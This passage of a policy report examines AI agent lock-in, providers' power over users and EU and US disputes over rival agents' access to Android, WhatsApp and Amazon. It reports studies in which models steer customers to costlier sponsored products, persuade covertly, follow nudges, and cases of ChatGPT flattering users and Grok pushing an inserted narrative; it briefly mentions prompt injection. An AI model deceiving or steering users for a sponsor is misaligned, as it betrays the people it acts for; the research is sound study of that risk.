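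OpenClaw users still depend on a model company unless they run a model themselves. That company sets the price, can withdraw an old model and receives whatever the Gateway sends. FitzGerald suggests changing models regularly so that no company collects a complete record. This spreads the record out but gives personal data to more companies. An open model on the user's own machine avoids both problems, but it needs a powerful computer and is usually less capable than the best commercial models.

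Someone leaving OpenClaw can easily copy its memory files, but another agent may not be able to use OpenClaw's automations, skills or way of organising notes. Because the program is open source, others can continue it if its developers lose interest or change direction. This may matter because OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, has joined OpenAI. Nvidia has built a version called NemoClaw, which uses its own models by default but lets users choose others.

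OpenClaw makes the model easy to replace and lets users hold their own data, but they take on some of the burden of being independent. A hosted service could offer much of the same freedom without that burden if it let people choose the model and download the agent's memory and automations. FitzGerald proposes part of this as a minimum standard: a right to export memories, chats and uploaded files in formats that people can read.

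### Bundling with an office suite or phone

A built-in agent can keep users even when it has no memory of them. People who already use Google's or Microsoft's office products don't have to install Gemini or Copilot, connect a mailbox or pay another bill. A rival that costs $20 a month has to be worth $240 a year more than the agent the user already has.

Exporting data does not reduce this difference. Frazier and Joseph discuss two remedies that might: requiring companies to sell versions without an agent, or letting customers substitute a rival agent. Europe has tried the first with other software. In 2025, Microsoft settled an EU case about its Teams chat app by promising to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price.

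How a company presents the choice also matters, because customers can't choose an alternative they don't know about, however easy it is to move. In October 2025, Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers when it added Copilot to their subscriptions and raised the price. The regulator said Microsoft had told them to accept the change or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that left Copilot out. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

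On a phone, price and convenience would still favour the built-in agent even if regulators gave rivals the same access to the system.

### The case for integration, and the evidence on switching

People may stay with an agent because they value what it does, such as remembering their preferences well, rather than because they are locked in. A built-in agent can make fewer errors because one company designs both the agent and the calendar. That company is also responsible for security, which FitzGerald accepts is harder to manage in a modular design. Skrmetti and Frazier, who favour laws requiring portability, allow that a barrier may be justified if it keeps data away from untrustworthy companies.

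Chatbots have also been fairly easy to leave. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* tells readers that there is little to learn and that the main difficulty is moving their saved context. The new chatbot can still answer questions if they skip that step. Companies have a reason to keep improving their import tools because each hopes to attract the others' customers. In the illustrative example, a chatbot user has no connections or automations to rebuild, so at most the 260 minutes of corrections would apply, and probably far fewer.

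This is a good reason to doubt predictions that memory alone will stop people from switching. It is weaker evidence about agents, because their users also have to replace working automations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* predicts that companies' lasting advantage will come increasingly from understanding individuals over time. If so, leaving could get harder with each year of use, even while new users find it easy to choose an agent.

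There is little evidence about what people do in practice. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative observed that some people were choosing AI services for their values instead of their performance, sometimes in immediate reaction to the news. Engadget mentions anger at OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as one reason for leaving ChatGPT. These accounts show that some users switch, but they include no figures and don't separate people who left from people who opened a second account.

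Muse's rapid growth is ambiguous in the same way. Existing products did not stop people from trying a new one, but many of Muse's users may never have had another agent, and others may have kept their old one. A more useful figure would be the share of people with working automations who move them to a competitor and close the old account. Agent providers could measure at least part of this but have little reason to publish it.

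## What power an agent's provider gains over its users

A user who would need ten hours to switch to another agent will tolerate a lot from their current provider. This makes four of the provider's powers matter more: it can see across the user's accounts, choose among options on the user's behalf, refuse or suspend service, and change the behaviour of every user's agent at once. Search engines, shops and phone makers have had some of these powers for years, but usually over one part of a person's life.

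### How providers gain and use these powers

*A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with access to several accounts can build a fuller profile of a person than any single platform can. FitzGerald notes that building such a profile used to require data brokers and tracking cookies. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider can usually read the profile too.

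Meta already uses AI conversations commercially. It was due to start using people's chats with its Meta AI chatbot on 16 December 2025 to choose the ads and recommendations in their feeds, Roytburg (2025) reported. Users could not opt out, according to Fortune (2025), although Meta excluded some conversations and, at first, people in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Advertising brings in about 98% of the company's revenue. In a case closer to an agent's, Meta's privacy policy allows it to train AI and target ads with anything users share with its new Mac app, including data from their business Google accounts, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). The policy does not show how much of the Google account data Meta has used.

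A provider gains power over its users' choices because users see so few of the options. An agent asked to buy a kettle may compare dozens and show only the one it bought. FitzGerald compares this with Google's placing of rival shopping services below its own in search results, for which the EU fined it €2.4 billion. A search page, though, shows at least some alternatives. Documented cases of a large provider secretly taking payment to influence its agent's choices are hard to find, so most of the evidence about this power comes from experiments.

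A provider can refuse service by closing an account, blocking a kind of task or withdrawing a model. This often protects people, for example from fraud, but mistakes can harm users. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after its software flagged photos he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost his email, photos and phone number. Losing an agent would also stop its automations in other companies' services. The maker of a model has similar power over other companies' agents that use the model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a programming tool, had to its Claude models, with a few days' notice.

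A provider can change every user's agent with a single update, because hosted agents share a model and a set of standing instructions. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. According to Social Media Today, Zuckerberg has said that Meta's Muse agents will eventually learn from one another, which could spread both useful ideas and mistakes quickly.

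### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that these powers will grow if today's large internet companies, or firms trying to replace them, control agents. They distinguish an intermediary that represents one side of a deal, as a lawyer does, from a platform such as Amazon, which stands between two sides, takes value from both and sets the terms on which they meet. A "platform agent" would play this second role in nearly everything a person does online.

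Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to make surveillance more harmful. Targeted advertising changes the behaviour of only a small share of a very large audience. An agent with years of someone's messages and purchases could tailor its influence to that person. Users who stop doing their own research would also be less likely to notice if the agent favoured the provider's products or those of paying sellers. The agent's knowledge of the user would make it harder to switch providers. The agent could also decide which news the user sees and how to present it, and enforce the provider's rules by refusing to act.

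They consider this the default outcome because the large companies already have the users and the data, have billions of dollars of AI investment to recover, and can buy or obstruct newcomers. They propose instead an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. To make such agents practical, they call for public access to computing power and open models, shared technical and safety standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting these agents out.

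Advertising in ChatGPT is a partial test of the argument. OpenAI (2026) began showing ads on 9 February to logged-in adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans, and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It promises that answers will stay "independent and unbiased" and conversations private. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a grocery delivery ad that follows recipe ideas. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that an audit using 91 simulated accounts found lower-income users were more likely to see ads.

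An ad below an answer does not change the answer, so this is much milder than what Kapoor and colleagues fear. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot check whether a company has subtly tuned the answers as well. Ads of this kind also suit a chatbot better than an agent. If an agent buys a kettle overnight, nobody reads the page where an ad could appear, so a seller who wants to influence the purchase has to influence the agent's choice.

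Other companies have held back from advertising for now. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Muse has no ads either, and Meta's AI chief told Axios that Muse subscriptions help cover computing costs. Meta (2026) also promises to keep Muse data out of its advertising systems.

Meta's promise counts against the prediction that a platform company's agent will automatically support the company's older business. It is weak evidence about the future, because the promise is a policy and Meta changed its policy on Meta AI chats in 2025. The planned version of Muse that only the user can decrypt would make the promise much harder to break. Meta could still steer users' purchases, because the agent on the encrypted machine would run Meta's model and follow Meta's instructions.

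### How shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure what influences an agent's choices. Each page showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. The agent saw a screenshot and had to buy one product for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Because the changes were random, a consistent difference in what the agent bought must come from them, not from the products' quality.

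They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score *U* that adds up the effects of its features:

chance of choosing product *j* = e^(*U* of *j*) ÷ the sum of e^*U* for all eight products

For GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" tag lowered the score by 0.248. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^−0.248, or about 0.78, so a 10% chance of purchase falls to 8%. The table shows how three changes affect a product that starts at 10%.

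| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents discounted advertising but favoured products carrying the shop's own endorsement tag, so whoever awards that tag has a great deal of influence. Position also affected their choices. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much to a seller as being able to double the price. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they received a plain list instead of a web page.

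Wording had a less consistent effect. The researchers had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three-quarters of the tests, the new description made no significant difference, but in one it raised a phone cover's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 percentage points. Purchases also varied by model. Claude chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time.

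These agents had no information about their user and chose from a single page. A user who states a preference can change the result. Telling the agents to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it and less influenced by "Overall Pick". The models were from 2025, but newer ones have the same problem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operate a screen and found them highly susceptible to nudges, such as a preselected option. Reasoning before acting changed which nudges worked best but did not remove the effect.

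In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers negotiated with agents for up to 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes or building services, with features such as parking. Every model tested chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

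Customers did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The value they got, minus what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. But when the search reliably supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Whoever runs the search may therefore affect customers' results as much as the agent's provider does.

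Unlike Allouah and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that the leading models had almost no preference for a position in the search results. Bansal and colleagues' test used three identical businesses, while the other used eight different products, so a bias measured in one shop may not carry over to another.

### Bias and deliberate steering

An agent's preference for the top row is a bias that may be unintended. In steering, the provider deliberately makes the agent favour someone through its instructions, its training or the options it retrieves. Both may leave the user with the same overpriced kettle, but better testing can reduce a bias, while steering calls for rules about conflicts of interest. A provider that discovers a profitable bias and leaves it in place falls somewhere between the two.

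Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily models steer customers toward sponsored products. They told 23 models that the company running them earned a commission from certain airlines and suggested giving those airlines priority. A customer then asked for a flight, and the sponsored option cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent one. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

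Wu and colleagues chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward famous brands can't explain the results. The experiment shows how models behave when a company asks them to favour sponsors, but it isn't evidence that any company has done so.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that one short added request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The request didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, such as predatory loans. Users also have to suspect a conflict of interest before they think of adding the request, and someone who set up an automation months ago may not be there to add it.

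A chatbot can also steer people who make the final choice themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
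| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion had a much larger effect than placement alone. The labels lowered the share who chose sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people with sponsored books were about as willing to keep them as people in the other groups were to keep theirs, so the experiment doesn't show that they ended up with books they disliked. An agent with a payment card could buy a sponsored product without having to persuade the user.

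Labels may also fail to reach the user. MCP servers, which supply agents with tools, can put ads in their results, and the model's answer may include the ad but omit its label. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible server addresses in November and found evidence of ads on 579 (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. Server operators had inserted most of the ads that the researchers could trace, so a rule aimed only at agent providers would miss them. The researchers propose a standard label in the data itself, which the agent's software could show to the user whatever the model writes. This kind of advertising is still rare, though the researchers could not examine the many servers that require a login.

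Some of the ways an agent can steer users leave no specific content to label as sponsored. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate and balanced answer can still lead someone towards a sponsor. "Check reviews before buying" may be good advice or a way to send people to a particular review site. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how an agent can also steer users through the questions it asks. An agent that asks about comfort but never about budget favours expensive hotels before it recommends any.

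Most research on AI shopping has sent researchers' own queries directly to models instead of testing the products that consumers use, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). This approach can reveal a model's biases but will miss any instructions the provider adds to its product. To distinguish bias from steering by the provider, an auditor could send the same requests to the model directly and to the product, then compare the choices. If the product's choices shifted towards sellers that pay the provider, and shifted back when the payments ended, that would be strong evidence of steering.

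### When every agent fails on the same day

Suppose 100 million people use one provider's agent, and each agent has a 0.01% chance of a serious failure on any given day. The average number of people affected is 100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000 a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily number varies, is:

√(100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 100

The provider would then see between 9,700 and 10,300 failures nearly every day and could plan for them. If each failure were a mistaken payment of $50, refunds would cost about $500,000 a day.

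A shared fault, such as a bad update, could instead cause the failures. If it has the same 0.01% chance of occurring each day, each person's risk is unchanged and the average is still 10,000 failures a day. But the failures now affect everybody at once, on average one day in 10,000. The standard deviation rises to about 1 million, and the refunds for such a day would come to $5 billion. The chance of at least one such day in ten years is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%.

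In practice, failures are partly shared between users. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two users' failures and *n* is the number of users, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). With so many users, a correlation of just 1% would raise it from 100 to about 100,000, so even a small shared element adds more to the variation than all the independent failures together.

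For example, an update might change how agents shorten a long context so that they drop the rule "ask before paying". The next morning, millions of agents could pay every invoice in their users' inboxes, including fake ones. Banks would get more calls than they could answer before most users had noticed the payments.

Whether a shared failure is catastrophic depends on what the agents do and how quickly someone can stop them. If every agent archived the wrong newsletters, 100 million people would be affected, but they could move the newsletters back. An outage of a few hours would also be tolerable as long as people could still open their own mail and banking apps. The danger is much greater when the actions are hard to undo, happen before anyone can intervene and overload something that other people need. If a false news story led millions of agents to move their users' savings out of the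 same bank, the bank could fail, which would also affect customers who had never used an agent.

Ordinary software has come close to this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals and forcing airlines to cancel thousands of flights. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

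Releasing an update to 1% of users first would limit the initial damage in the example to 1 million people, if the fault appears quickly. It wouldn't help against a weakness that every agent already has, such as a form of prompt injection that an attacker saves to use on a single day. Bank-enforced spending limits would help in both cases. Competition between providers helps less than it seems to if their agents run on the same model.

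### What a loyal agent could do

The same powers can work for the user. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that people already face AI systems designed to work against them, such as social media feeds built to hold their attention and airline software that adjusts fares to what they will pay. An agent working for the user could filter the feed to suit them and compare flights across dates and airlines. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents, so he has a stake in the argument. The near-optimal results in Microsoft's simulated market suggest these benefits are plausible, at least when the agent gets good search results.

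Kapoor and colleagues add that an advocate could combine several social media feeds, or run a group chat for friends who use different apps. People often stay on a platform because everyone else is there, and such an agent would weaken that reason. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that an agent that compares sellers and finds substitutes can save people time and money, but warns that the balance changes when the agent handles information about other people, as in a messaging app. A loyal agent also needs permission to connect to the platforms whose hold on users it is meant to weaken.

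Agents are also well suited to managing privacy across services, because each company's settings cover only that company. Xu and Li interviewed 12 people about this and found that they relied on improvised manual methods. The most popular agent in their survey, a "Digital Identity Manager", had an 80% chance of being preferred to the least popular. Participants trusted the AI to be more accurate than their own efforts. But to find and delete someone's old posts everywhere, an agent needs a view across all their services, which makes it dangerous if it doesn't serve their interests.

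Kapoor and colleagues claim that, with suitable safeguards, advocates would be a "pareto improvement" on platform agents, meaning some people would gain and nobody would lose. OpenClaw's security record makes this doubtful for people who would have to maintain their own agent. The argument is stronger for a middle course, in which a company runs the agent and handles its security but is legally obliged to put the user first.

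### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Trustees, lawyers and, in the United States, investment advisers have a legal duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. People who act on someone else's behalf generally have the same duty. An AI agent is not a legal person, so any such duty would have to fall on its provider.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law. The ACCESS Act, a US bill that Boulos supports, would make large platforms open interfaces to outside agents that users choose. Its 2019 version would also have barred those agents from managing an account for their own benefit at the user's expense. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could carry a credential certifying that they owe users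 such a duty.

A duty of loyalty would affect the four powers unequally.

| Power | What the duty could require | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing across accounts | Using the data only for the user's purposes | Theft and court orders |
| Choosing for the user | Refusing payment from sellers, or disclosing it before the purchase | Biases nobody intended |
| Refusing service | Reasons, notice and time to export data | Disagreement over which refusals are justified |
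| Changing every agent | Notice of changes that affect users' interests | Faults that testing missed |

A duty of loyalty leaves gaps for biases and faults because it concerns motives, and a loyal provider can still be careless. Lawyers have a separate duty of competence for this reason. An equivalent duty for agent providers might require them to test for known biases and release updates gradually.

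Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to Balkin's idea in 2019. A company's directors have duties to its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that a company funded by advertising could also be loyal to the customers whose data and attention it profits from. One answer is that companies must obey the law even when it costs them money, as investment advisers do. This argument is stronger for a specific ban, such as one on secret payments from sellers, than for a general duty of loyalty, which a company could interpret in its own favour. But if a ban stops providers from charging sellers, they may charge users more or offer less for free.

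To show disloyalty, enforcers would need a record of the main alternatives the agent considered and any payments the provider stood to receive, as well as what the agent bought. Regulators could also run tests like those of Wu and colleagues, in which the sponsor is chosen at random.

A duty of loyalty to the user also doesn't protect the people the user deals with. An agent could serve its user loyally by keeping Ana's medical details for years or by bluffing in a negotiation with a small restaurant. The duty would need limits, like a lawyer's duty to a client, and Ana would still have to rely on privacy law.

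## Who decides which agents may enter apps and devices

An agent can serve its user only in the apps and on the devices it can enter. To arrange dinner with Ana, it needs a phone that lets it respond to the user, a messaging service that lets it write to Ana and a booking site that doesn't block it. Three different companies may control these, and any one of them can stop the task.

Control over entry can determine which agents succeed, whatever their quality. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, points out that people generally carry and use only one mobile device, so an AI company has to reach them through that device. The company that makes the operating system decides which software can start when the user speaks, read the screen or press buttons in other apps. A messaging service can choose which automated accounts to allow, and a website can try to block automated visitors. Many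 of these companies also supply AI products. Google has Gemini, Meta has Muse and the Meta AI chatbot, and Amazon launched its own agents in 2025.

In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, ordered Google to open Android and Meta to open WhatsApp to other companies' assistants. In the United States, an appeals court refused to let Amazon use anti-hacking laws to keep out a rival's shopping agent.

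### Android's eleven features

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the hardware and software features that Android controls. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how this applies to AI assistants, in a decision covering 11 features in four groups. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and many of the features that make an assistant useful are available almost exclusively to Google's Gemini.

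| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button | Open when the user holds the button down | No |
| Invocation | Wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | App data stored on the device | Search data from many apps in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
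| Context | Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Ask another app to do a defined task | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app through its buttons | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the device | Use Google's small built-in models on equal terms | No |
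| Resources | Its own models on the device | Install and run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Suppose an Android user wants a rival to Gemini to arrange the dinner. The user says the assistant's wake word while cooking. It reads the conversation with Ana, checks the calendar and reserves a table through the booking app in a hidden window while the phone plays music. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, argues that missing just one of these capabilities would make fair competition with Gemini unrealistic. For example, an assistant that can do everything except respond to a wake word will lose users to one that is easier to reach.

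Android gives AI assistants two ways to act in other apps. With structured integration, an app's developer offers a set of tasks that the assistant can request, such as "send a message" or "create a note". Google has to make several of its own apps available this way, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. With screen automation, the assistant uses the app's buttons in a separate virtual window. The Commission's account of screen automation mentions the user's consent but not the developer's, so agents may still be able to operate a booking company's app even if the company offers no structured tasks.

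Google must provide all 11 features free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and they must work as well for rivals as for Google. Google can't limit access to the phone's default assistant or add unnecessary steps for users. If Google adds a new function to one of the features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

Google must deliver most of this with the next major version, Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. By Wolters Kluwer's count, the decision keeps twelve of the thirteen features in an April draft. The Commission counts eleven, probably because it treats proactive suggestions as part of context-aware intelligence and access to Google's own apps as part of structured integration.

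The decision leaves Gemini with one large advantage, because manufacturers may still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and accept payment for doing so. Users will be able to choose another assistant, but many people never change a default, and lock-in makes switching harder for those with working automations.

### Google's security objection and the certification scheme

When the Commission opened the case in January 2026, Google said that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security, and that such rules were often driven by competitors' grievances. The security concern is reasonable. An assistant with all the context and action features could read a stranger's message in one app and act on it in another. This risk, known as prompt injection, is a good reason to check an assistant before giving it those features. A small company may also be slow to fix a flaw that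 affects many phones.

But Gemini has similar powers and reads the same messages. The danger is therefore a reason to test every assistant, including Google's, and does little to justify reserving the features for one company. Google may know Gemini well and be able to repair it quickly, but users and regulators would need evidence from outside Google to confirm this.

Apple, which has similar duties for the iPhone, filed objections to the draft measures in May. One legal error it alleged was that the Commission wanted to extend access beyond what a gatekeeper does with its own services. On this view, if Gemini did not use a feature for some purpose, rivals could not demand it for that purpose either. This would limit the risk from untested uses, but also let Google decide what kinds of assistant can exist on its phones.

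The final decision partly addresses the security objection. For five of the features, Google may limit access to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. These conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial ones. The Commission says this applies in "exceptional circumstances", but the five features include every way of acting in other apps and most ways of reading from them.

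The choice of features is also a little odd, since an assistant may need certification to change the screen's brightness but not to receive a live feed from the microphone and camera. This may be because ordinary Android apps can already ask the user for access to the microphone and camera, while the five restricted features would give an assistant access that other apps can't normally get. Assistants still need the same consent from the user for ambient data as Google does.

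Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Google and independent third parties will certify assistants, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. A developer that applied on 1 May and whose assistant failed four weeks later would have about nine weeks left before the August deadline, enough for two more attempts if it worked fast.

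Wolters Kluwer's main criticism is that certification returns to Google some of the discretion that the Commission had taken away:

- Some of the conditions are hard to measure. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" or be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".
- Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals.
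- Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users. The decision does not define how strong this evidence has to be.

The commentary also finds the scheme inconsistent with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which concerned connected devices such as watches and headphones. That decision rejected the idea that a gatekeeper could choose which companies benefit from the law, and it treated trust as too subjective a ground for excluding them. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission may now see agents as riskier than connected devices. This would be a sound reason for a different approach, because an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can send email or order food in its user's name. It justifies some form of screening, but it doesn't explain why a competitor should have so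 much influence over the result.

Outsiders will also have less information than the draft promised. The April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for public versions of the others. It also replaces several specific requirements for APIs, the interfaces through which software makes requests, with general requirements to provide the same functions. A developer can test whether a published API works, but it is harder to establish that a rival's assistant performs as well as Gemini through some other mechanism.

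Wolters Kluwer describes this change with two terms from political science. Under "fire alarm" oversight, anyone affected can spot a problem in public information and complain. Under "police patrol" oversight, the regulator has to look for problems itself, which takes more staff. But general demands have the advantage that they can still apply after changes in Android's design that would make a named API obsolete.

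The decision is binding but sets no fine for non-compliance. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), proceedings of this kind clarify what the law requires and do not assess whether a company has complied. To punish Google for a slow or unfair certification scheme, the Commission would have to open a separate case. Google can challenge the decision in court.

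### Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp

Companies use an interface called the WhatsApp Business API to send order notifications and answer customers. AI companies also used it to let people message their assistants on WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would exclude rival assistants from 15 January 2026. *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that Meta AI was the only assistant available on WhatsApp from that date.

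The complainants included the developer of Poke, a text-message assistant, and Agentik, a French start-up, according to GDN Online. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said in a speech that half of the complainants were American (European Commission, 2026). The Commission opened an investigation in December and sent Meta formal charges in February. The charges left out Italy, where the national competition authority had already imposed a temporary order, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*.

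In March Meta offered to readmit rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force*. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures.

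For example, if WhatsApp charged a hypothetical fee of five cents per reply, a rival assistant that sent a user 20 replies a day would owe $30 a month for that user (0.05 × 20 × 30). That is more than the $20 Meta charges for a basic Muse subscription, and the rival would still have to pay for its own computing. Meta wouldn't have this problem, because any fee for its own assistant would move from one part of the company to another.

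On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before October 2025, while the investigation continues. EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* reports that Meta had five working days to comply. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys, according to Chan's (2026) *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

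The Commission published the full text on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The restored terms include free "service messages", so an assistant can again reply to its users without a per-message fee.

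Meta objects that the order lets OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The objection has some merit, because long conversations with an assistant may put more load on WhatsApp than a parcel delivery notice, and OpenAI could afford to pay. But the order restores terms that Meta itself set before it changed its policy. A fee based on the cost of carrying the messages, which an independent accountant could check, would address Meta's complaint without letting it set its rivals' costs.

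It is harder to say whether rivals need WhatsApp. ChatGPT has its own app and website, and a great many people use it without WhatsApp. Poke depends far more on messaging. In *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable to rivals or just attractive, and on whether refusing it eliminates effective competition. The Commission will have to prove its case to a higher standard than it needed for the temporary order.

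Meta appealed the EU's interim antitrust order on WhatsApp to the General Court in August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, so Meta has to obey it unless a court decides otherwise. It is unclear how many rivals have returned and how well their access works. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, points out that the Commission has used its power to impose interim measures only twice under current EU competition law. In an earlier case, in 2001, the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but the court suspended them within months and the Commission later withdrew them.

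The security risks are much smaller here than on Android. An assistant on the Business API receives the messages people send it and can't read their other conversations or operate their phones. Someone may still tell it private things, or forward a message from Ana, but they run the same risk when they use the assistant in its own app. A strict security test would therefore be hard to justify as a condition of entry, though ordinary checks against spam and fraud would make sense.

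### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon wanted to keep a rival's agent out of its shop. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it works like this:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it, as any browser would.
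2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its agents were not welcome. It also wanted Comet's user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to identify itself to a website, to show when the Assistant was active. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant with that information, but Perplexity did not provide it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

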